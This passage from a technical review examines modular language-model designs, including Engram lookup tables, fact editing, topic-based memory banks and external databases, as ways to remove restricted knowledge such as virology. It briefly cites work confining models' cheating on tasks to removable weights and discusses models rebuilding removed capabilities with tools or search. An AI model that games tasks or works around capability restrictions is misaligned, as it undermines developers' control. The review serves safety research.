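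Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* that reasoning should be trained separately from knowledge from the start. Predicting the next token rewards any pattern that lowers the loss, including superficial ones. They would instead start with reinforcement learning on artificial puzzles that use few symbols, then adapt the model to ordinary language. The finished model would learn to read from and write to an external memory, and would reason over a short stretch of text, which leaves fewer accidental patterns to exploit.

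They haven't built this model, and their experiments support only parts of the argument. In one experiment, they asked six models to write simple programs in two obscure programming languages, with the full rules and some worked examples in the prompt. In the language with only eight commands, five of the models printed a two-letter word correctly at most 13% of the time. OpenAI's o1, which had much more reinforcement learning, succeeded 65% of the time with ten examples. None of the six sorted a list of five items correctly more than 1% of the time. These models date from 2024 and are far behind today's best. Programming with eight commands is also awkward for anyone, so the failures don't show that stored knowledge was to blame.

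Another experiment trained networks to play Go on a small board. A network that learned only by reinforcement won 66% of its games against one that had first imitated expert games, and 92% when a stronger penalty kept the imitating network close to its imitation of the experts. This is evidence about how to teach a skill, but not about whether facts can be stored separately, because Go has no body of facts to store.

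### How Engram looks up a phrase

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from DeepSeek and Peking University, introduces Engram, which adds a lookup table to a mixture-of-experts model. Their starting point is that an ordinary transformer has to work out what a familiar name refers to each time it appears. They cite an earlier analysis of how a model processed the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the last word, the first two layers represented only the country, layers 4 and 5 represented the title, and layer 6 represented Diana herself.

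Engram replaces some of this work with a lookup at two of the model's 30 layers:

1. The program treats tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space as the same token.
2. At each position, it takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens as keys. If each word is one token, the keys at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" are "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".
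3. It turns each key into row numbers with hash functions, which are fixed formulas that always give the same number for the same key. There are eight for each length of key, and each has its own table. The program therefore reads 16 rows, which it joins into one memory vector, e.
4. A gate compares the memory vector with the residual stream and decides how much of it to let through.
5. After some light processing, the model adds the result to the stream.

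The gate is

gate = σ( norm(h) · norm(K e) / √d )

and the amount let through is gate × V e. Here h is the stream at that position, d is its length, and K and V are matrices learned in training. The function norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the cosine similarity between the two vectors is s, the number inside σ is √d × s, leaving out any learned scaling. In a model with d = 2,560, a similarity of 0.1 opens the gate to 0.99, and a similarity of −0.1 closes it to less than 0.01.

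The model needs a gate because the table lookup uses only the last three tokens. "The Milky Way" retrieves the same rows in a text about galaxies and in one about chocolate bars. Attention has brought information from earlier in the text into h by the time of the lookup, so the gate can use h to suppress a bad match.

A bad match can also come from a collision. With about 100,000 distinct tokens, there are about 10 billion possible pairs and a million billion possible triples, many more than the table has rows. Unrelated phrases therefore have to share rows, and Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TF-Engram* that a shared row can become an ambiguous mixture of their meanings. Using eight hash functions helps, because two phrases that share a row in one table usually have different rows in the others. Ma and colleagues instead gave each phrase its own entry, calculated in advance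 without training the language model. This raised a small Qwen model's average score on ten tests from 57.6 to 59.4.

In Cheng and colleagues' trained model, the gate opened most at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and stock phrases such as "By the way". The table therefore holds common wording as well as information about the world.

### Trading experts for memory

A mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its weights unused on any one token. Cheng and colleagues tested how best to divide these spare weights between experts and a memory table, keeping the model's total size and the computation per token fixed. In a model with about 10 billion weights, the loss was 1.7248 with all the spare weights in experts and 1.7109 with about 20% of them in the table. Moving 20–25% to the table worked best at both model sizes tested. Moving about 60% gave roughly the same loss as moving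 none, and moving more made the model worse. A table can store a vector for a phrase, but it can't do the calculations that an expert does.

They then trained two larger models on the same 262 billion tokens. Each had 26.7 billion weights and used 3.8 billion of them per token. One had 72 routed experts in each layer, while the other had 55 and used the freed weights for a table of 5.7 billion weights.

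| Test | Experts only | Experts and table |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia from memory) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts about named things, from memory) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| BBH (varied difficult tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 58.4 | 60.6 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 37.8 | 40.8 |

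The two tests of recall improved least, and the largest gain in the results above is on BBH, which tests reasoning much more than recall. If the table were simply a better place to keep facts, the recall tests should have improved most.

Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that a lookup that identifies Diana at layer 2 leaves the model more layers for everything else. When they compared the two models' internal representations of names, layer 5 of the model with the table was most similar to about layer 12 of the model without it. The predictions of the model with the table also settled in earlier layers. In a smaller model, a single table worked best at layer 2 and became less useful the later they placed it, as the explanation predicts.

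The table may also free attention heads from piecing together nearby words, leaving them more capacity for distant ones. After further training on long texts, the model with the table scored 97.0 on finding several items hidden in a long text, and the other model scored 84.2. On keeping track of variables through a long text, they scored 89.0 and 77.0, respectively.

The scores are good evidence that a model can store fixed phrases separately without losing reasoning ability, at least at this size. But the resemblance between layers doesn't prove that the model uses the extra depth to reason.

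### Switching the table off

The most direct test of separation is to remove the output of Engram's table from the trained model and measure what remains. When Cheng and colleagues did this, the model kept only 29–44% of its original scores on tests of factual knowledge, with the lowest on TriviaQA. It kept 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in a supplied text. Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit left 74–86% of the score on questions answered from memory, so removing Engram's output comes much closer to switching off factual recall.

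The test is less informative about reasoning. The model never trained without its table, so switching the table off gives the later layers unfamiliar input. Cheng and colleagues warn that this adds noise to results on tasks that mix several abilities. They concentrate on facts and reading because those results were the clearest. Training with a table improves reasoning, but we don't know how much reasoning ability a model would keep if it lost the table.

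The loss of recall also has more than one possible explanation. To answer a trivia question about the Princess of Wales, the model must recognise who she is and then recall something about her. If the table supplies only the recognition, the model will fail without it even if the fact is stored in an expert in a later layer. The test therefore shows that recall depends on the table, but not that the table contains all the facts.

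Removing virology is also difficult because the rows belong to short phrases rather than subjects. A developer would have to find every phrase that matters to virology and erase its rows, which other phrases share. Some of these phrases, such as "cell membrane", also occur throughout the rest of biology.

### Changing a fact in the table

*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a developer can change individual facts by editing only the table. The experiments used LongCat-Flash-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model with a similar table. The paper also lists DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next among recent models with such tables, so the method may apply to models that people already use.

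Suppose a developer wants the model to believe that Alex has moved from Lab M to Lab N. The method first has the model write several versions of the question about Alex's employer, because different wording retrieves different rows. It then searches for a single change to the memory vector that makes the model answer "Lab N" to all of them. Finally, it works out how to change the rows so that they add up to that vector:

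minimise ‖A U − B‖² + Σ λⱼ ‖uⱼ‖²

Each row of B is the desired change for one version of a question. A records which phrases each version contains, and U lists the changes to the table, where uⱼ is the change for phrase j. The penalty λⱼ is larger for short or common phrases, because many unrelated texts contain them.

For example, suppose the target change is a single number, 1, and the question contains a common phrase with a penalty of 1 and a rare phrase with a penalty of 0.25. The best solution changes the common phrase by 0.17 and the rare one by 0.67, four times as much. The total change is 0.83, slightly less than the target.

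After 2,000 edits on a standard test, the model gave the new answer 99.5% of the time when asked in the original wording and 97.0% when asked in wording the method had not used. The best competing method on unseen wording, which edits the experts, reached 67.1%. The model's score on unrelated facts fell from 86.8% before the edits to 85.2% after them. After 5,000 edits, it kept over 96% of its average score on six general language tasks. The largest drop was in judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, perhaps because the two sentences can retrieve different rows and only some rows had changed.

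Cai and colleagues also tested whether the model could reason with its new facts. They made edits from 3,000 cases and asked the model questions that take several steps to answer. When the model had to answer immediately, their method did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. When the model could write out its steps, accuracy with their method was nearly three times that with the next best method, and the advantage held for questions that needed four facts.

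The difference arises because the lookup retrieves a row only when the matching words appear in the text. Suppose a second edit moves Lab N to Oslo, and someone asks which city Alex works in. If the model first writes "Alex works at Lab N", the words "Lab N" retrieve the edited row about Oslo. If it answers immediately, those words never appear and the row isn't used. The model can therefore reason with facts in a table like this mainly when it writes the reasoning down.

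Editing a fact, however, doesn't necessarily remove the old one. When Cai and colleagues disabled the changes for a particular fact, the model went back to preferring the old answer. Because they had kept the original rows, this result doesn't show whether the old fact was in the table or in the rest of the model. A developer who wants to delete a dangerous fact would need to know where the fact is stored, and would also need a relearning test, which the study doesn't include.

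### Blocks of weights fetched by topic

Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2026) divided knowledge by topic instead of by phrase. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, they combined a small model that is always on, called the anchor, with a large bank of extra feed-forward neurons. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents by similarity into 16 groups, then split each group into 16 smaller ones and repeated the split twice, which gave four levels with 65,536 groups at the lowest. A group can have its own block of neurons. For each document or question, the program finds the closest group at every level and adds those groups' blocks to the anchor.

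A block therefore learns only from documents on its own topic. Pouransari and colleagues argue that this keeps training on other subjects from overwriting rare facts. The anchor learns from documents on every topic and should end up with what is common to all of them.

They also trained one general-purpose block of the same size for comparison, to check that any benefit came from fetching the right block. "Specific" below is the average score on seven tests that require particular knowledge, such as trivia, and "Common" is the average score on six that don't, such as working out what a pronoun refers to.

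| Anchor (weights) | Bank | Fetched | Specific: general block → fetched blocks | Common: general block → fetched blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 4.6 billion | 18 million | 35.7% → 40.3% | 47.9% → 48.7% |
| 410 million | 12.7 billion | 50 million | 41.8% → 45.9% | 55.5% → 56.1% |
| 1.4 billion | 21.1 billion | 153 million | 51.3% → 54.9% | 64.4% → 64.5% |

Fetching the right blocks from the memory bank helped on tasks that needed specific knowledge and made almost no difference on others, as we'd expect if the bank held mostly specialised facts. The effect was strongest for rare facts. An ordinary model with 1.4 billion weights gave the correct atomic number for only 17% of the least-mentioned chemical elements, compared with 83% for the version with a memory bank.

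Pouransari and colleagues also blocked the part of the bank that best matched the question. With a sixteenth of the bank blocked, the 410-million-weight model's accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%. This is closer to what a developer removing virology would want than anything in Engram, because the blocked parts correspond to subjects. But the researchers call the result preliminary, and they don't report what else the model lost or how quickly fine-tuning would bring the atomic numbers back.

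The anchor makes removal less reliable because it also trains on the restricted subject. The best results came from training the anchor on everything first, then training it further together with the bank. Freezing the anchor while the bank learned lowered the score on specific knowledge by only about a point with the smallest anchor (39.2% instead of 40.3%). A developer could therefore train the anchor on filtered text, freeze it, and train only the bank on virology, much as Roland and colleagues did with adapters.

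### A database the model learns to query

A third design keeps facts as readable text. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained these models (also called limited memory language models) to consult a database in the middle of a sentence. Each row links an entity and a relation to a value, such as (Napoleon, birth date) → August 15th, 1769.

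To build the database, the researchers had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents, then trained a smaller model to do the same for about three billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced 54.6 million rows and a version of Wikipedia with a query inserted before each marked fact. During pre-training, the main model learned to write the queries but was not trained to predict the values they returned, so training did little to make it memorise them. When the finished model writes a query, a program finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value into the text.

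Zhao and colleagues tested a model with 382 million weights on two tasks. FactScore measures the share of correct statements in short biographies the model writes. T-REx measures how often the model supplies the missing word in a factual sentence.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same size and data | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| With database | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Same model, database off | 12.8% | 38.5% |
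| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 34.0% | 60.5% |

With its database, the small model performed nearly as well as a model 18 times its size. It scored about the same as an ordinary model on five tests of language understanding. With the database off, it still completed 38.5% of the factual sentences. Some of these answers can be guessed from the sentence, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the model's weights.

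Forgetting a fact means deleting its row. The researchers tested this on a model with one billion weights, using facts about 200 invented authors. After they deleted the rows for 5% of the data, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers from those of a model that had never trained on those facts. Its other abilities didn't change, whereas the unlearning method NPO made its model worse in general. Deeb and Roger found that invented facts learned in fine-tuning are unusually easy to remove, but that matters less here because the model had apparently never memorised the values, since its loss on them stayed high throughout training.

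Deleting a fact from an external database works only while the developer controls the database. Anyone with an old copy can restore the deleted row without fine-tuning the model.

The database's rows also suit only some kinds of knowledge. A row can hold a birth date or a capital city, but Zhao and colleagues say that finding a format for knowledge that isn't about a single named thing is still a challenge. They compared their approach with the more common one of retrieving whole Wikipedia articles and adding them to an ordinary model's prompt. The database did better on biographies (23.9% against 20.1%, in a model with 355 million weights), but the articles did much better on sentence completion (75.8% against 58.7%). They suggest that full passages cover more than the rows do.

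### What has to stay in the core

All these designs leave much knowledge in the part that is always on. Zhao and colleagues argue that the weights should hold facts that apply to everyone, such as that a person has a mother and was born at some time and place, rather than facts about one person, such as the name of Napoleon's mother. Karpathy similarly conceded to Patel that a model that had to look up everything couldn't think in its head, so the core needs some basic curriculum of knowledge but not the esoteric parts.

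The line between that curriculum and reasoning isn't sharp. Han, Pari and colleagues discuss the objection that knowledge and reasoning are inseparable. If a man finds his coffee unbearably hot and pours it into another cup, most people would expect the second cup to be porcelain, not metal, but it is unclear whether they infer this or remember what people do. A system that often meets the same problem may also benefit from storing the conclusion, which turns reasoning into knowledge. Han and colleagues reply that a model can combine the two for efficiency as long as it can separate them when a problem is new.

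Concepts also have to stay in the core because a model needs them to select what to look up. Suppose someone asks why a vaccine works poorly against a new strain of a virus. A database might contain the relevant protein's sequences in both strains, but the model will look them up only if it has learned that antibodies recognise particular shapes and that mutations can change those shapes. These concepts are also part of immunology, so a developer could hardly remove them from the core without harming other subjects.

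Methods are even harder to move. A row that links Napoleon to a date can't hold a procedure of the kind Ruis and colleagues studied, and Engram's keys are only two or three tokens long. The blocks in Apple's memory bank could in principle hold methods, since they train on whole documents about a topic, but the study tests them mainly on facts and leaves the anchor's reasoning to future work.

A developer could store the methods as text for the model to retrieve. This may not work well, because most models in the experiment with obscure programming languages could hardly use the rules even when given all of them. The exception was o1, the model with the most training in reasoning, so a core model with stronger reasoning may be able to make much better use of a manual. That would make stored methods more useful to an approved laboratory, but it would also help anyone who could supply their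 own virology manual.

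## What would a modular model need, and what would it cost?

To build a modular model, a developer has to label what belongs in each module, keep that material out of the shared core, and show that the separation survives fine-tuning and the training that turns a model into an assistant. None of the designs described so far has met all of these requirements. In the models tested, modules needed little extra computing, so labelling, testing and engineering would probably cost more. Even perfect separation can't stop a strong model from working out some of the missing knowledge. How much it can work out depends on whether the subject relies mainly on reasoning or on experiments.

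### The case for separate parts

The general argument for modularity is older than today's neural networks. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Whenever the phone rings, an unfinished assembly falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora makes stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. To add n parts in a row without interruption then takes, on average,

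additions = (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01

For Tempus, n is 1,000, so he needs about 2.3 million additions. Hora needs 111 assemblies at about 10.6 additions each, or about 1,170 additions. Tempus therefore takes roughly 2,000 times as long (Simon's rougher estimate was 4,000).

Simon concludes that complex systems made of stable parts are common in nature because they are the ones that have time to evolve. He calls many of them nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts affect one another only weakly. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, where thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, but differences between rooms last for days. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently, and in the long run only its average temperature affects the others. If a language model worked like this, a developer could study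 or change its virology module without having to follow the rest of the model.

The watchmaker argument doesn't transfer directly to language models, because training adjusts all the weights together and interrupting it doesn't undo it. The parity experiments by Michaud and colleagues are a closer match, since their networks learned a large problem only when they also trained on its parts. But those parts were steps in a larger skill, so such a hierarchy can help a network learn without making its parts removable. Simon also allows for an exception that resembles a shared core. Most industries in an economy depend strongly on only a few others, but consumers are linked to nearly all of them.

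Roland and colleagues argue for modules by appealing to least privilege, a computer security principle under which each user gets only the permissions a task requires. Screening conversations with a classifier doesn't meet this standard, because the model still has every capability.

Separate parts might also be easier to inspect and replace. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) want to interpret modules in isolation, which they say is feasible only if the modules hardly interact.

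The researcher who pruned code out of language models in 2023 had a more ambitious hope that one part of a model might hold its goal, which would let a developer swap in a better goal and keep the skills. Nobody has found such a part. Ward and colleagues confined cheating on tasks to removable weights, but cheating is a habit and may be much simpler than a goal. If a model's goal were easy to replace, someone who stole the weights could replace it with a worse one.

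### The case for sharing

One objection is that large models are efficient because everything in them can share the same space. Golechha and colleagues give a mathematical version. A layer of n numbers has room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. Dividing the layer into k separate parts reduces that number sharply:

undivided: about e^(cn)  divided: about k × e^(cn/k)

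The constant c depends on how much overlap between directions the model can tolerate. If the undivided layer has room for a trillion directions, the same layer split into four equal parts has room for only 1,000 in each, or 4,000 in total.

This is a limit on how many directions could fit, and a real model may need far fewer. The loss is also largest when the parts are equal and share nothing. GRAM avoids most of this loss by keeping a large core and making each module about a tenth of the core's size. Its modules may also benefit from sharing. Roland and colleagues think GRAM did well on the subjects it kept partly because it had trained on all four restricted subjects, while each filtered model had trained on at most one of them.

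The results of Han and colleagues also suggest that sharing neurons across all abilities isn't always best. One explanation for specialised brain regions is that they save energy by keeping fewer neurons active at a time. A language model's loss doesn't penalise active neurons, yet the models developed largely separate neurons for language and for three kinds of reasoning. Some separation may therefore help with prediction itself. But virology and immunology may not separate as easily as grammar and physical reasoning, which are very different abilities.

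A second objection comes from the history of AI. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that methods built on human knowledge of a subject help at first but eventually lose to general methods that use more computing power. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in an understanding of chess. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat those that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. On this view, making virology a separate unit imposes a human category on a network that could find better ones.

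Sutton's argument is about what makes AI systems more capable, whereas modules are meant to give developers control, and a developer might accept slightly lower quality in return. GRAM also builds in very little, since the developer only decides which weights can learn from virology, and training determines how those weights represent it. Sutton's objection would be much more serious if the loss in quality grew with model size, because competitors without modules would pull ahead. Roland and colleagues saw no sign of this in models with up to five billion weights, but leading models are far larger.

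Developers would also have to accept more complexity. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that using GRAM in production would take significant effort and that leading developers may prefer to avoid it. The extra computing is a smaller obstacle. In their experiment with an 800-million-weight model, training five filtered models took five times as much computing as training one ordinary model, while training with GRAM took the same amount as the ordinary model. Running the model with one module on uses about 10% more feed-forward weights, and storing it with four modules takes about 40% more.

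Testing could become much more expensive. If each module can be switched on or off, four modules give 16 possible settings and twenty give over a million. Each setting is in effect a different model that could fail in its own way. A developer could offer only a handful of settings and test those thoroughly, but would then lose much of the flexibility modules are meant to provide. The expense makes most sense for a developer who would otherwise have to train several models or withhold a useful capability from everyone.

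### Requirements and tests

Roland and colleagues point out that no single number can rank these methods, because removal, quality, durability and cost compete with one another. A usable modular model would have to meet at least seven requirements:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| A boundary that people can label | Several experts label the same texts independently and mostly agree. A classifier trained on their labels also works on unusual kinds of document. |
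| A core that doesn't learn what a module holds | With the module off, the model does no better on the subject than a model of the same size that never trained on it, even when some training text had missing or wrong labels. |
| A core that works with any module absent | With each module off in turn, scores in every other subject match those of an ordinary model. Neighbouring subjects get their own scores, not just an average. |
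| Modules that combine | With several modules on, each subject's score matches its score with only its own module on. |
| Resistance to relearning | Restoring the subject takes as much data and computing as teaching it to a model that never had it. |
| Survival through later training | The model passes the same tests again after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. |
| Evidence from tasks | The model solves new problems that take many steps, in the subjects it should keep. It fails at such problems in the removed subject, even with extra time to think. |

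A developer has to run all these tests on the same model with the same settings, because a model can easily pass some by failing others. For example, a core that is bad at everything would pass a test of whether virology knowledge had been removed. With selective gradient masking, the setting that isolated biology best also left the model poor at biology when the reserved weights were turned on.

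The boundary should be tested first because the other tests rely on it. Experts may agree that a paper on how a virus copies itself is virology, but disagree about one on how immune cells recognise the virus. If they disagree about a fifth of the texts, no classifier can agree with all the experts, and the developer has to make a policy decision about what the module is for. The test with missing labels should leave a whole type of document unlabelled, rather than a random half of the texts as in the GRAM experiment.

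Later training could break the separation in two ways. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to reward correct science answers. If the virology module is on during this training and the core's weights can change, the core may pick up some virology. If the module is off, the core may change so much that the module no longer works with it. The developer therefore needs to check that the model still lacks the capability with the module off and still has it with the module on.

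### Trying to get modules without labels

Labelling would be unnecessary if training could produce useful modules by itself. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that trained networks often divide into clusters of neurons more easily than untrained ones, and that training methods that promote clustering could increase this with little loss of accuracy. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, suggest that ordinary networks stay tangled because rearranging the neurons within a layer doesn't change the loss. When they gave the neurons positions in space and penalised long connections, visible modules formed on many simple tasks.

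Golechha and colleagues tested the idea on larger networks, including language models. They assign the neurons on each side of a weight matrix to clusters, then measure how much of the matrix's strength connects neurons in the same cluster:

C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² where i and j are in the same cluster) / (sum of all Wᵢⱼ²)

Suppose a matrix has two inputs and two outputs, and each of two clusters contains one input and one output. If the weights within clusters are 3 and the weights between them are 1, then C, the share of the squared weights that lies within clusters, is (9 + 9)/(9 + 1 + 1 + 9) = 0.9. At C = 1, the clusters don't interact. With two clusters, an ordinary image classifier reached only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division.

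To make a network more modular, they reward a high C during training:

total loss = prediction loss − λC

Most experiments used four clusters and set λ to 40. The reward separated the clusters. A one-layer transformer learned a simple kind of arithmetic perfectly, and every part of it divided cleanly into clusters.

Separate clusters were not necessarily specialised, however. In the image classifier, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but clusters in an ordinary network also specialised in classes of image. A small Gemma language model trained on chemistry questions showed hardly any specialisation by type of problem, and it performed worse than the ordinary version. In GPT-2, most examples that a single cluster could handle alone were handled by only one or two of the four clusters, which hints at specialisation. But for 80% of the examples, no cluster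 in the tested layer could produce the right answer alone.

The clearest benefit was smaller circuits. To find each circuit, Golechha and colleagues removed connections from the image classifier until only those needed to recognise a given class remained. The ordinary network's circuits had 61% more weights on average than the modular one's. The reward acted directly on only 1,024 connections between clusters, about 0.4% of the network, so it must have changed how the rest of the network was organised. Smaller circuits would make a model easier to study, but a developer would still have to work out which cluster to delete.

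The reward favours clusters that don't interact, whatever each one does. Four clusters could each do a quarter of the work on every subject and still get a perfect score, as long as later layers combine their results. Golechha and colleagues suspect instead that they looked for modules at the wrong level of detail. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) gives this explanation some support. In one type of small network that had learned several tasks, 74% of the neurons specialised in one of two tasks. In another type, particular combinations of neurons specialised, but individual neurons did not. A method that sorts whole neurons into clusters would miss modules made of such combinations.

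*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) got more meaningful groups by making modules compete for examples. The network kept its accuracy, and with more modules, it sorted the data into finer groups. But the method divides only a few layers, so other layers could still mix everything together. Even if it worked throughout a large model, the groups would follow patterns in the data. People decide where to draw the line between virology that a company wants to restrict and virology that a medical student needs, so someone would still have to label at least some examples.

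### Rebuilding a missing capability by reasoning

A model that reasons well might rebuild a removed capability from first principles, from documents or with tools, and developers want to keep that reasoning ability. This is the hardest objection to removing capabilities. Barez and colleagues raised it about unlearning, but it applies to every removal method.

One way to study this is to train a model on old text and test it on newer ideas. *Introducing talkie* describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on text from before 1931. The researchers gave such models problems in Python, a programming language that dates from 1991, with a few Python functions in the prompt as examples. The models solved some of the problems, with a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was right. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five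 places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. Its correct answer was almost the same code, with a plus sign changed to a minus.

The model had evidently learned that decoding reverses encoding, and it could apply this in a notation that was new to it. This is a small but real case of a model regaining part of a missing skill. But it had examples to copy from and many attempts, so it didn't derive programming unaided.

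A second project gave its model evidence instead of examples. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* started from a model trained on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text and then trained further on physics. Its developer then used reinforcement learning to teach it to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for observations such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. This version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics test, and a later version did better. The model had to do some reasoning, but people supplied the experimental results.

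Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested the much harder test of whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could derive general relativity. Einstein completed that theory in 1915, largely by reasoning from a few known facts. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's developers expect to find enough historical text to match GPT-3.5, a 2022 model. Today's leading models are far stronger. The old-text experiments show that even weak models can do some rebuilding, but they can't show how much a leading model could do.

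The answer probably depends on how a reasoner can check its progress. Simon gives the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who has to guess the whole combination needs, on average, about 50 billion billion attempts, but only about 500 if each dial clicks at the right setting. Programming provides similar feedback, because a model can run its code, read the error message and try again. In mathematics, it can check each step of a proof. A model without a cybersecurity module could use such feedback to recover much of what it had lost, given enough time and somewhere to run programs.

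A model that only has a computer can't get such feedback for much of virology. Which mutations let a virus infect a new species depends on details of particular proteins, and scientists learned many of the answers by experiment. Reasoning can narrow the possibilities, but often not to one. Still, a model can sometimes infer one set of experimental results from another, as Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein model did for viruses. Specialised prediction software could also replace some experiments, so a developer who removes virology from a model has to consider which tools the model can use.

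Access to documents also weakens removal, because even a filtered model can use knowledge it reads in a prompt or finds by searching. But some expertise is hardly written down. People learn to keep cells alive in a laboratory, or to see why an experiment failed, mostly through practice. An ordinary model may have little of this knowledge, so removing a module can't take much of it away.

Removal is therefore most useful for knowledge that appears in the training text but is hard to derive and hard to find elsewhere. To measure how much of a subject is like this, a developer can compare an ordinary model with one that has the subject's module turned off, giving both the same problems, thinking time and tools. Suppose the ordinary model solves 80% of a set of virology problems and the other solves 30%. With ten times as long to think, they solve 82% and 40%. With a search tool as well, they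 solve 85% and 75%. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 42 with more thinking time, and then to 10 with search. In this example, the developer would gain more from restricting the search tool than from removing more virology from the core.
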